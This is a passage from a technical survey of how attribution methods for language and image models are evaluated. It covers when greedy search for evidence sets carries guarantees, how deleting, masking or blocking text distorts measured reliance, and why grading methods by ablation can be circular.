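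A weaker version of the guarantee covers gains that are only roughly submodular. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, give a proof based on the submodularity ratio $\gamma$, the largest number for which

$$\sum_{i \in B} \bigl[g(A \cup \{i\}) - g(A)\bigr] \;\ge\; \gamma\,\bigl[g(A \cup B) - g(A)\bigr]$$

holds for all the separate sets $A$ and $B$ that matter to the search. The left side adds up what the sources in $B$ contribute one at a time, and the right side has what they contribute together. If the gain is monotone and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, greedy search reaches at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best gain.

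Two examples show how much the ratio can vary. In the first, used earlier to compare search procedures, the two facts raise the log-probability by 3 and 2 separately and by 5.9 together. Counting sufficiency only, $\gamma$ for sets of two sentences is therefore 5/5.9, or 0.85. This guarantees that greedy search achieves at least 57% of the best gain, though in this example it finds the best pair.

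In the example with the Red party, $t_1$ and $t_2$ contribute nothing separately and 5.9 together, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the guarantee is empty. Greedy search gets a sufficiency gain of 3 out of a possible 5.9. If the $d$ sentences raised the log-probability only to −5.9, greedy search could get a gain of only 0.1. When sentences raise the log-probability only in combination, greedy search can therefore get an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible gain.

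### Why the combined score does not meet the conditions

Researchers who explain image models have used greedy search for the same purpose, and have often justified it by analogy with submodular functions. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, proved that the analogy fails for the usual score. They divide an image into regions and write $G(S)$ for the model's response, such as the probability of a class, when only the regions in $S$ are visible. With $V$ for all the regions, the score is

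$$F(S) = G(S) + G(V) - G(V \setminus S).$$

The first term measures sufficiency and the other two measure necessity. If we replace regions with sentences and let $G$ be the log-probability of the answer, then $F(r) = 2v(C) - v(\emptyset) - 2a(r)$, where $a(r)$ is the combined score at $\alpha = 0.5$. The set with the highest $F$ therefore has the lowest combined score.

The proof uses the fact that the scores of a set and of everything outside it always add up to the same number. In the Red party example, $\{t_1, t_2\}$ scores 1.5 and $\{d_1, d_2\}$ scores 4.4, for a total of 5.9. Adding a source to a set $S$ therefore brings the same gain as adding it to the set of all the other sources outside $S$, which shrinks as $S$ grows. If the score had diminishing returns, the source's gain couldn't rise as $S$ grew. It also couldn't fall, because the outside set would be shrinking. The gain would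 then have to be constant, which would make the score modular, meaning that every source contributes a fixed amount whatever else is in the set.

Greedy search can go wrong because returns may diminish for sufficiency and then increase for necessity. Suppose a text contains three copies of the fact that supports the answer. The first copy chosen brings a large gain because it is sufficient on its own. The second brings almost none. The third brings a large gain again because choosing it leaves no support for the answer in the remaining text.

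So if the equally weighted score is modular, sorting sentences by their individual scores gives the best set of every size, and the claim by Pirenne and colleagues is correct. If it is not modular, the standard guarantee doesn't apply even to a step-by-step search. The score is unlikely to be modular for real text, because that would rule out both redundant sentences and sentences that work only together. The theorem doesn't cover unequal weights. With all the weight on sufficiency, the score can be submodular for a text that only repeats itself, but not for one containing a pair like $t_1$ and $t_2$.

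Gu and colleagues also describe a test. If a gain is monotone and submodular, the improvement at each greedy step can't be larger than the one before. In the Red party example, continuing until no sentences are left gives improvements of 1.5, 1.45, 1.5 and 1.45, and the rise at the third step rules out submodularity. Gu and colleagues plotted how two object-detection models responded to one image as regions were added. Grounding DINO's curve mostly flattened, while Florence-2's became steeper. Anyone who has built a reference set step by step can run the test without further model calls, though passing it doesn't prove that the conditions hold.

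### How well greedy search does anyway

Greedy search can perform well even without a guarantee. Gu and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier CLIP ViT-L/14 had labelled correctly and divided each into 50 regions. They revealed the regions in the order each method had ranked them and averaged the probability of the correct class across the steps, a measure called insertion AUC. Greedy search scored 0.824, and the best method that did not search for sets scored 0.676.

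PhaseWin is a faster approximation of greedy search. It scores all the remaining regions once and accepts the best. It then shortlists regions whose gain is close to that of the best region, leaves those with a middling gain for the next round, and drops those with a very small gain. After that, it rescores only a few shortlisted regions at a time until their gains become too small. On the same photographs, PhaseWin had an insertion AUC of 0.799 with 872 model calls on average, compared with 1,736 calls for greedy search. The loss was larger with another classifier, CLIP RN101, where the AUC fell from 0.653 with greedy search to 0.598 with PhaseWin.

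Gu and colleagues prove a guarantee close to $1 - 1/e$ for PhaseWin under different conditions. They assume that regions fall into blocks with similar content, that the first region from each new block brings a large gain, with diminishing returns across blocks, and that each further region from the same block adds only a small remainder. If every block has at least two regions, the image can be split so that each half contains part of every block. Both halves should then score close to the maximum, but their own symmetry only allows the two scores to add up to about one maximum. The small remainders therefore have to add up to at least as much as the gains from the first regions. This is possible with many regions, but it makes the conditions much less natural than they sound.

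Li and colleagues measured most directly how far greedy search falls short on a score with both removal and recovery. They looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the small language model Pythia-410M. Their prompts contained two symbols in varying numbers, and they measured how the counts shifted the model's preference between two answer words. A perfect set of heads scores 1. Half of the score measures how much of this effect disappears when the chosen heads are switched off, and the other half measures how much returns when the heads' outputs are replaced with averages from prompts with the opposite counts.

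For pools of eight heads, they compared greedy search with a search over every subset. The greedy score was at most 0.021 to 0.043 below the best score, depending on how the symbols were ordered. But the guarantee's conditions clearly failed. Between 17% and 31% of the measured additions lowered the score, so the score wasn't monotone, and the lowest estimates of $\gamma$ were between −5.8 and −2.6.

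This is encouraging for the use of greedy search in practice. But eight heads have only 255 non-empty subsets, whereas the main search chose up to 12 heads from a pool of 48, which has about 70 billion sets of 12. Li and colleagues warn that a small loss in the small pools does not guarantee a small loss in the full one. They also note that their theorem applies to an unnormalised version of the score, not the one used in the search.

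A similar problem appears in work on training data. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, define information loss as how much more uncertain a model would be about one prediction without a group of training examples. They note that information loss isn't submodular, so greedy search has no performance guarantee. They replace it with information gain, the reduction in uncertainty from training on the group alone, and state that this is submodular and that greedy search on it has the $1 - 1/e$ guarantee.

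That statement isn't always true for a single prediction. Suppose the prediction depends on an unknown number $w_1$, one training example gives a noisy reading of $w_1 + w_2$, and another gives a noisy reading of $w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent. The second example alone gives no information about $w_1$. Once the first has been added, the second helps separate $w_1$ from $w_2$, so its gain rises from zero. The two examples play the same role for the prediction as $t_1$ and $t_2$ do for the share of seats.

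Tailor and colleagues justify the replacement by showing that the two measures agree when the noise in the data is very large. In that limit, both measures reduce to a sum of separate contributions from each example. Sorting examples by their individual contributions is then optimal, as with a modular score, so the difficulty that greedy search was meant to handle does not arise.

### Rivals that catch up with a greedy reference

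The results of Pirenne and colleagues show some sign of the problem. On LooGLE questions whose evidence is close together, TracLLM's group of four sentences reached the reference value for sufficiency, although its sentences individually had much worse sufficiency gaps than the reference sentences. The reference sentences lost their advantage as a group, presumably because several of them carried the same information.

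TracLLM matches the reference's average over many questions. If the reference were the best possible on every question, TracLLM could do this only by matching it on every question. More likely, TracLLM did better on some questions and worse on others, which suggests that the reference is not an upper bound. This evidence is limited because the result concerns sufficiency, while the reference ranking optimises the combined score, so even a perfect reference could lose on sufficiency alone. The plotted averages also have error bars, so a small difference may remain.

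Pirenne and colleagues count it in TracLLM's favour that its scores are generally closer to the reference values than those of the other methods. Being closer is better only while the reference does better than the method. Once a method does better than the reference, a larger distance would be an improvement.

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case, in which a model wrongly answered "yes" to a question about an image. The greedy ordering of the image's regions had an insertion AUC of 0.772 for that answer, while an ordering that began with a set of regions found by a different search had 0.889. They chose the image to illustrate their method, so we can't infer from it how often this happens, but one case is enough to show that a greedy result isn't an upper bound.

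Their search, TRACE, draws many random sets of exactly $k$ regions instead of building a set one region at a time. It scores each set as a whole, keeps the best few, and makes the regions in those sets more likely to appear in the next draw. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best set found. This can find two regions that are useful only together, if some random set contains both. Gu and colleagues say that the result is not a certified optimum.

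CoPair, a second method in the same paper, merges regions into larger groups, keeps the groups with the best individual scores, and tests every pair among them. With four sentences and a shortlist of two, it would keep $d_1$ and $d_2$, so it would never test $\{t_1, t_2\}$.

### Ways to justify the word "bound"

Exhaustive search gives a true bound because it tests every set of a given size. For a context of 40 sentences, scoring every set of one or two sentences for both gaps takes about 1,640 model calls, or a little over three minutes at TreeFinder's average speed on HotpotQA. Adding sets of three raises this to about 21,400 calls and about 45 minutes. Calls take longer on LooGLE's texts of about 470 sentences, where TreeFinder averaged 0.8 seconds per call. At that speed, scoring the pairs alone would take about 220,000 calls, or about two days, per question.

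Vafa and colleagues made this kind of check for 40 short passages. The greedy sets averaged 1.2 times the smallest possible size, so greedy search returned more than it needed on at least some passages. Likewise, if the model needs both $t_1$ and $t_2$ to prefer the right answer about the Red party, a search that starts with $d_1$ returns three or four sentences when two are enough.

Longer contexts need checks that take less compute, which can show that a reference is poor but can't prove that one is optimal. A wider beam helps if it is wide enough to keep the right first sentence. In the example, a beam of two keeps $d_1$ and $d_2$ and misses the best pair, while a beam of three also keeps one of the $t$ sentences and finds that pair. A text with twenty vague remarks about the share would need a beam of 21. So the small improvement that Zhou and Shah found from wider beams on film reviews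 may not carry over to questions with several steps.

Exchange steps address the same weakness with less computation. After the search, one tries replacing each chosen sentence with each unchosen one and keeps any swap that improves the score. Starting from $\{d_1, t_1\}$, replacing $d_1$ with $t_2$ lowers the score from 2.95 to 1.5. One round of swaps takes 350 calls for five sentences out of 40, and 4,650 for five out of 470. The method can still miss improvements that require replacing two sentences at once.

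On sufficiency alone, backward elimination deletes $d_1$ and $d_2$ without any loss and arrives at $\{t_1, t_2\}$, which forward addition misses. On the equally weighted combined score, it does no better than forward addition and ends with a pair that scores 2.95. When two searches return sets with different scores, we at least know that the worse set isn't optimal.

The sufficiency gap also has a lower limit that can be found without a search. A log-probability can't be higher than 0, so the gap can't be lower than the answer's log-probability with the full text. If that log-probability is −0.1 and a reference set has a gap of 0.02, no other set can improve on the reference by more than 0.12. This shows that the reference is good in absolute terms when the model was confident of its answer, but a margin of 0.12 is too wide to separate methods that differ by 0.01. The necessity gap has no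 such limit, because removing sources can make an answer arbitrarily improbable.

The easiest improvement is to compare each method with the best group that any method found. Pirenne and colleagues already had to score the groups chosen by TreeFinder, ContextCite, TracLLM and the reference ranking to plot their results. They could take the lowest of the four scores for each question and group size without any further scoring, and no method in the comparison could then beat the reference. This would be the best known score, which a new method could still improve on, and that is a reason to publish the groups along with the averages.

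## What removal does to the model

The reference sets and scores described so far all assume that the change in an answer's log-probability when a source is removed equals the model's reliance on that source. This is true only if removal takes away the source's information and does nothing else. But deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences around it, or leave a text unlike anything the model saw in training. Either effect can shift the probability, and the score includes that shift in the measured reliance.

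In most work on supplied texts, researchers delete words before the model reads them. They can also leave the text intact and change signals inside the network, which avoids some of the problems with deletion but creates others.

### Deletion changes the meaning of the remaining text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove a source by deleting its tokens, though they note that they could have used a placeholder instead. Removing a source can change the meaning of the text that remains. In their three-sentence example, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" refers to Charlie in the full text, but to John once the sentence about Charlie is deleted.

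Suppose someone asks which city John sometimes visits, and the model answers that the text doesn't specify one. Removing the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, so the text now states that John visits San Francisco. The original answer becomes much less likely, and the sentence about Charlie gets a high leave-one-out score. That sentence deserves some credit, because the model needed it to work out who "He" was. But the size of the drop reflects a false statement that the deletion created.

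Keeping only a few sentences causes the opposite problem. The question might be which city Charlie sometimes visits. The third sentence contains the city but refers to him only as "He". A model given only the question and this sentence will probably treat "He" as Charlie and answer correctly. The sentence looks sufficient, although in the full text the model had to use the second sentence to determine which of two men "He" meant.

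Larger sources, such as paragraphs, reduce the problem because they often contain both a pronoun and the name it stands for, but they locate the evidence less precisely. An experimenter could also replace pronouns with names before splitting the text. The model would then answer from an edited document, so the experimenter should first check that the model still gives the same answer with about the same probability.

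### Inputs unlike the training text

Even when deletion leaves the meaning of the other words alone, the model may not handle the shortened text sensibly. A language model learns to predict each word from all the words before it. If an experimenter wants the probability of a third word given only the first, the correct value is an average over everything the missing second word could have been:

$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_k f(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2 = k)\, f(y_2 = k \mid y_1),$$

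where $f$ is the model's usual prediction. Computing this average is impractical for long gaps, so experimenters give the model the incomplete text and take whatever probability comes out. Vafa and colleagues call a model compatible if the two values agree, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that they do.

Removing most of a model's input can make its predictions unreliable. When GPT-2's only input is the word "the", in any position except the first, its top prediction for the next word is "the" again. Vafa and colleagues also trained a small model on strings of 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and then whichever digit was more common. Given only a few of the random digits, a model should be uncertain about the final one. The model's predictions didn't reflect this uncertainty after ordinary training, but they did when training often included incomplete strings.

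Deleting a whole sentence from an article is milder, because what remains is still mostly ordinary prose. Deletion represents a reader whose document never contained the sentence, which is the comparison that defines contributive attribution, whereas the average above represents a reader who knows that a word is missing but not which one. Sentence deletion is therefore meaningful even if the model isn't compatible in the strict sense, but the model does have to respond sensibly to short and disconnected texts.

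*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines why unfamiliar inputs are a problem at all. Hooker and colleagues had objected that one can't tell whether a model does worse because it lost information or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak. They argue that for one trained model, the prediction clearly changed because the experimenter replaced some words, and that a model to which the altered input was familiar would be a different model.

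Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data about which words count as evidence. On inputs unlike the training data, the model's response also depends partly on its random starting weights and on settings that its designers chose for other reasons. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and an experimenter measures a word's importance by how much the predicted chance of a positive label falls when a mask token, a placeholder that never appeared in training, replaces the word. If the classifier gives "good" a 95% chance of being positive and the placeholder 50%, the importance of "good" is 0.45. Another training run might give the placeholder 90%, and the importance would be 0.05, although both classifiers learned the same thing about "good". Hase and colleagues leave to future work how much these factors affect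 explanations in practice.

### Comparing ways to remove words

Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words from the input of a text classifier.

| Method | What happens to a removed word |
|---|---|
| Slice out | It disappears and the text closes up |
| Mask token | A placeholder takes its position |
| Attention mask | It stays in position, but the network can't draw on it |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace the numbers that represent it |
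| Marginalise | Another model proposes words for the gap, and the classifier's predictions are averaged over them |

The study trained ten copies each of two classifiers, BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, on two tasks. In SNLI, the model decides how two sentences are related, and in SST-2, it judges the sentiment of a sentence. The study then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy. All five removal methods acted on the same words, so any difference in accuracy comes from the method.

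The attention mask and the mask token did best. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.5 percentage points less accurate than mask tokens. With RoBERTa on the same task, slicing words out was up to 4.7 points less accurate than the attention mask. Marginalising comes closest to the correct average in the formula above, but it regularly trailed the best method by more than 10 points.

Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered text is to the model. But the two best removal methods also keep the remaining words in their original positions, so the model can detect where words are missing. These methods may therefore do better partly because they preserve more information. A further test suggests that familiarity matters more. When BERT was trained on SNLI with incomplete inputs, accuracy after removal rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between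 the four methods retested almost disappeared. Each method still preserved the same position information, so that information can't have caused most of the original differences.

### Search finds the inputs a model handles badly

Unfamiliar inputs matter most when a search is used to choose which words to keep. Hase and colleagues compared several searches with LIME and other standard methods, typically allowing each method 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. One baseline, random search, draws random sets of words and returns the best one. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets, tries small changes to each, and keeps a change whenever it improves the score. Unlike greedy search, it can drop a word it selected earlier. It was the only method that consistently beat random search.

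They ran every method on ordinary classifiers and on classifiers also trained on incomplete inputs. The table shows sufficiency on SNLI and comprehensiveness on BoolQ, in percentage points. As in ERASER, lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Method | SNLI sufficiency, ordinary | SNLI sufficiency, retrained | BoolQ comprehensiveness, ordinary | BoolQ comprehensiveness, retrained |
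|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

On SNLI, both random and local search found fragments that made the ordinary classifier slightly more confident than the full input did. For the retrained classifier, even the best fragments lowered confidence by about 14 points. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs make it easier to find sets of words that push the classifier's confidence to one extreme. Much of the apparent sufficiency therefore came from how the ordinary classifier reacted to fragments.

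This is a particular problem for reference sets, because a search tests hundreds of altered texts and keeps the one that scores best, which favours texts to which the model responds oddly. In an extreme case, Feng and colleagues deleted one word at a time until they reached nonsensical two-word questions, and models still gave their original predictions. A method that never tests altered texts can't benefit in this way, and would look worse than the reference even if its choices were closer to what the model used.

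Retraining can also change which method scores higher. Anchors looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction when other words vary. On SNLI sufficiency, it beat LIME by 8 points with the ordinary classifiers but lost by 4 with the retrained ones. Parallel local search stayed ahead on both measures in the table.

Hase et al. and Vafa et al. removed individual tokens and used models that are small by current standards. A recent language model trained on many excerpts and lists may be much less disrupted when whole sentences are missing. In that case, the measurement most vulnerable to distortion from removal is the sufficiency gap when only one or two sentences are kept, because almost nothing of the original document remains.

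### Training the model on incomplete text

The direct remedy is to train the model on incomplete text. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example, with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

Vafa and colleagues apply the same idea to language models that have already been trained. They briefly train the model further to predict the next word from text with random words hidden. Half of the time they show it the complete text, and otherwise they randomly choose how many tokens to keep, then which ones. Hiding each token with probability one half would work poorly, because a greedy search begins with one or two tokens. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, and 99% of texts of that length would keep between 464 and 560. The extra training took 15 hours on one graphics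 processor for GPT-2 Large.

The extra training didn't make GPT-2 worse on complete text. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to unseen text, fell from 18.3 to 17.1, probably because the test text resembled the new training text. A translation model's score on the standard measure of translation quality stayed at 34.8.

The extra training changed the evidence the search returned. On the template passages, greedy search needed an average of 13.1 tokens to recover GPT-2's prediction before the training and 7.1 after it. The share of sets with no word from the irrelevant sentence rose from 30% to 43%. All seven methods returned shorter sets after the training, and the methods' ranking by set length did not change.

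The original model may have relied on about seven tokens all along, with the other six only compensating for its trouble with fragments. Or the model may now use different evidence. Training with hidden words rewards predictions that stay accurate when any one word is missing, so it may teach the model to draw on redundant evidence that it used to ignore. Similar perplexity doesn't show which interpretation is right, because two models can predict equally well from different words.

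The retrained model is therefore no longer the one the experimenter set out to explain. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal, EVAL-X, which trains a separate model only to grade explanations. They argue that its scores may not reflect whether an explanation is faithful to the model that does the task. They avoid the objection by recommending that people also use the retrained model for the task. That is reasonable advice for someone building a classifier, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why an existing chatbot gave a particular answer.

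For an existing model, the extra training can at least serve as a check. If the methods rank in the same order before and after it, as they did in the GPT-2 experiment, the comparison between them probably doesn't depend on how the model handles fragments. The reference sets may still be wrong for the original model.

### Controlling how much text remains

A fair comparison between attribution methods also requires removing the same amount of text for each. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that two existing measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, don't ensure this. Both were meant to be gentler than deleting every word outside a chosen set. They keep each word with probability equal to its attribution score $s_i$, which is between 0 and 1, and replace the rest with zeros.

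Write $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ for how far the model's next-word probabilities move when words survive with probability $s_i$, $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ for how far they move when words survive with probability $1 - s_i$, and $\Delta_0$ for how far they move when every word is zeroed. The measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

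Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. Soft-NS is flawed because a method can raise it by giving every word a high score, which keeps more of the text.

On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores had a better Soft-NS than every method except Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan propose. Random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, while Grad-ELLM kept 62 words and had 0.138. DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, kept 20 words and had 0.087. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing each word's representation, kept 8 and had 0.032.

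Their corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every score to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that the average becomes a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, for example, average 0.36. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The order of the words stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected number. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

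After the correction, random scores had the lowest average π-Soft-NS on both Llama and Mistral, as expected. On π-Soft-NC, however, they still beat at least two real methods on each model. Either those methods are poor at finding all the words that matter, or zeroing many words disturbs the model so much that the choice of words makes little difference. We can't use the correction to distinguish these explanations, because it controls how much text remains but not how unnatural that text is. Huang and Chan acknowledge that inputs with zeroed words may still differ from natural text.

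Pirenne and colleagues partly control the amount of text by comparing groups with the same number of sentences. But sentences differ in length, so a method that tends to choose long ones gives the model more text when measuring sufficiency and removes more when measuring necessity, which can improve both gaps. It would be fairer to compare groups with the same number of tokens, or to compare each group with random groups of equal length.

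### Blocking attention to a source

To avoid editing the text, an experimenter can stop the network from reading part of it. When a transformer processes a token, it computes a score $a_i$ for how relevant each earlier token $i$ is, converts the scores to attention weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the information those tokens hold. Blocking adds a switch $m_i$, which is 0 for tokens of the blocked source and 1 for all others:

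$$\lambda_i = \frac{m_i\, e^{a_i}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{a_j}}.$$

Blocking a source leaves it in place, so later words keep their positions. But the other attention weights grow, because they still have to add up to 1. Suppose two copies of a fact have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and everything else has 0.2. If the experimenter blocks the first copy, the weight on the second doubles to 0.6. The model may then give the same answer by drawing more on the second copy.

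The result also depends on which tokens lose access to the source. If no later token can attend to it, the effect is close to deletion. "He" again comes to mean John, because the network can't attend to the sentence about Charlie when it processes the pronoun. Hase and colleagues tested this full attention mask on classifiers.

An experimenter can instead block the source only for the tokens of the answer. By then, the network has already processed "He" together with the sentence about Charlie, and the pronoun's representation can hold the information that it refers to him. This preserves the meaning of the text, but also some of the information that the experimenter meant to remove. The measurement shows whether the model used the source directly while producing the answer. A small effect doesn't show that the answer was independent of the source, because the information may have come through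 sentences after the source or through a statement earlier in the answer, as with the man whose age follows from his year of birth.

Huang and Chan also test two ways of setting the attention weights after words have been zeroed. In their main experiments, the network recomputes the weights, so the results partly reflect its ability to turn to other evidence. A second version reuses the weights from the original text, so the second copy in the example above would keep its weight of 0.3. This comes closer to measuring what each word contributed in the original run, but it also creates combinations of weights and content that the network would never produce on its own.

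Whether the weights are recomputed or fixed affects which method looks best. Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on both models with recomputed weights, but with fixed weights it stayed first on one model and fell to seventh of nine on the other.

### Zeroing and swapping internal signals

Researchers can also intervene on parts of the network instead of the text. They usually target attention heads and MLPs, the blocks that process each token's representation separately. These interventions show which components an answer depends on. They can also help show whether the model used the text at all, but they don't directly identify which sentence it relied on.

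Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero and tests whether the model still produces the answer. Zero may be far from the values the rest of the network normally receives, so it isn't necessarily a neutral replacement. Suppose a head's output consists of a nearly fixed set of numbers plus a small part that varies with the text. Later layers have adapted to the fixed part. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, so the resulting damage may have little to do with the text.

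Interchange, the activation patching that van Dort and Heuss used, replaces the component's output with its output on another input. The network produces each inserted value itself, so the value is less likely to cause damage merely by being unusual. But interchange only tests whether the component carries information that differs between the two inputs. If one text places a building in Seattle and the other in New York, swapping can reveal a component that identifies the city, but it will miss one that only signals that the answer should be a city, because that signal is the same in both runs.

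In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) used interchange to find which components a model needs to answer from a supplied text and which it needs to answer from memory. They had a language model write a short text for each of 1,000 factual questions. To test reading, they replaced the correct answer in the text with a similar one, for example by placing Seattle's Space Needle in New York. A model that answers "New York" must have taken it from the text. To test memory, they replaced the answer with a punctuation mark, so the model had to recall it.

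For each question, they also prepared a corrupted version with an unrelated subject and answer, such as a text placing Big Sur in California. They ran the model on both versions, then copied one component's output at the last position before the answer from the corrupted run into the original run. The component's score is $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability the model then assigns to the original answer. They ranked components by average score and copied the outputs of the top ones together, adding more components until the joint score was high enough.

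In Vicuna, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, swapping about ten attention heads was enough to reach a score above 0.95 when the models answered from the text. When they answered from memory, reaching a fairly high score required swapping more than 30. The most important components for the two tasks overlapped little, and the MLPs mattered more for memory. The main exception was one MLP in Llama-3-8B, which scored 0.9 on its own when the model answered from the text.

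This separation also matters for deletion. When a model falls back on memory because a sentence is missing, it may use components that contributed little when the sentence was present. Removing the sentence then changes both what the model can read and how it produces the answer.

The score has two weaknesses. A low probability for "New York" doesn't show that the swap moved the model towards "California", because damaging the network would also lower that probability. And the corrupted version changes both the question and the text, so some of the ten heads may carry information about the question instead of the text.

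Basu and colleagues also found that one head's attention tends to peak on the part of the text that contains the answer, and they use this attention as a fast attribution method. But heads of this kind still attend strongly to the answer in the text when the model answers from memory, so a high attention weight doesn't establish that the answer came from the text.

### Removal and recovery can favour different choices

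Li and colleagues guard against mistaking damage for reliance by using both interventions, which make up the two halves of their score for attention heads in Pythia-410M. Write $\Delta$ for the shift in the model's preference between two answer words when a prompt contains 150 copies of a symbol instead of 50. For a set of heads, the two halves are

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{zero}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

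Here $\Delta_{\text{zero}}$ is the shift that remains after zeroing the heads, and $\Gamma$ is the shift that appears after replacing their outputs with their averages from prompts with the other count. Li and colleagues average recovery over both directions, from 50 to 150 and from 150 to 50.

The tests guard against different mistakes. Zeroing can remove the preference by breaking the network, but broken components wouldn't move the preference to its value for the other prompt. A swap can change the preference even if other heads carry the same information and would preserve the preference after zeroing.

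Li and colleagues compared their method, which selects heads using both scores, with a simpler baseline called sensitivity-only selection. Both methods selected the same number of heads.

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Removal: Li and colleagues | Removal: baseline | Recovery: Li and colleagues | Recovery: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted symbol first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.920 | 0.974 | 0.960 |
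| Counted symbol last | 12 | 0.655 | 0.704 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.934 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| Random order | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.895 | 0.823 | 0.716 |

In every row, the baseline scores better on removal, tested by zeroing, and the method of Li and colleagues scores better on recovery, tested by swapping. Which method looks better therefore depends on the test. The differences in removal are small, and three of the four rows come from a single fixed pair of prompts, so they may not hold for other prompts. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) likewise reports that the ranking of attribution methods changes between interchange and zero ablation.

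Li and colleagues also used random heads as a control. They gave the model sixteen short reports about whether, for example, an item was open or closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Zeroing eight heads chosen on the symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while zeroing eight random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. Most of the 8.2-point drop must therefore come from the particular heads chosen, rather than from switching off any eight heads. The same control would work equally well for a supplied text, by deleting random sentences of the same total length as those being tested.

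### Whether any method of removal can be the reference

Deletion is the best test when an attribution is meant to estimate how probable the answer would have been had the document lacked a sentence, because deleting the sentence and scoring the answer measures that probability directly. Any odd effect of the shorter text on the model is part of the correct result. A company that wants to know what its chatbot would say if a page disappeared from its records needs no other test.

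Deletion loses this advantage when researchers use the result to describe how the model reached its original answer. Deletion then introduces an error if it leaves a stray pronoun that creates a false statement, or if it makes the model switch from reading the text to answering from memory. Blocking attention, fixing attention weights and swapping internal signals each avoid some of these errors, but each changes the computation differently, so none of them can serve as the reference for how the model reached that answer.

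Agreement between removal methods is still useful because they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose deleting a sentence, replacing it with a placeholder, and blocking the answer's tokens from attending to it all affect the answer. A pronoun left without its referent could explain the effect of deletion but not that of blocking, which leaves the pronoun's meaning intact. If deletion has a large effect and blocking has almost none, the information may have reached the answer through later sentences, or the deletion may have changed what those sentences mean. Reading the shortened text will often show which explanation is right.

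Agreement among tests can't rule out an error they all share. Deleting, replacing and blocking a sentence can all miss the model's reliance on it if the model also learned the answer in training. To rule out such errors, experimenters need cases where they already know what the model uses, such as networks designed by hand.

The most important check when grading attribution methods is whether the same method scores best under different kinds of removal. This check is quick on short contexts. Scoring each of 40 sentences once with deletion and once with a placeholder would take about twenty seconds in total at TreeFinder's average speed on HotpotQA. If replacing sentences with a placeholder instead of deleting them reverses the ranking of two methods, the experiment hasn't shown which one better identifies what the model relied on.

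## When grading by ablation is circular

Many attribution methods use ablation to choose sources, and researchers then use ablation to grade them. Critics call this circular, but the word covers four different problems:

- The reference is the output of one of the methods being compared.
- A method and its reference share an objective or a way of removing text.
- A method learned from the same signal that grades it.
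- Researchers treat good scores on a metric as proof that the metric measures reliance.

Each problem undermines a different conclusion, and one benchmark can have several of them.

### Using one method's output as the reference

Grading methods by how close their scores are to leave-one-out scores shows which methods resemble leave-one-out, but not which is best. Leave-one-out itself always ranks first, with a distance of zero, whatever the model relied on. In the earlier example where $s_1$ and $s_2$ state the same fact and $s_3$ is irrelevant, the leave-one-out scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0. A method that scores each sentence by how much it raises the log-probability on its own would give 5.8, 5.8 and 0. It correctly identifies both copies, but its distance from the leave-one-out scores is 8.1. A method that scores every sentence zero has a distance of only 0.14.

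Zhou and Shah make the general point that any attribution method can be turned into a metric that it wins. If a method gives the scores $d(x)$ to an input $x$, we can grade another set of scores $e$ by

$$m(x, e) = -\lVert e - d(x) \rVert.$$

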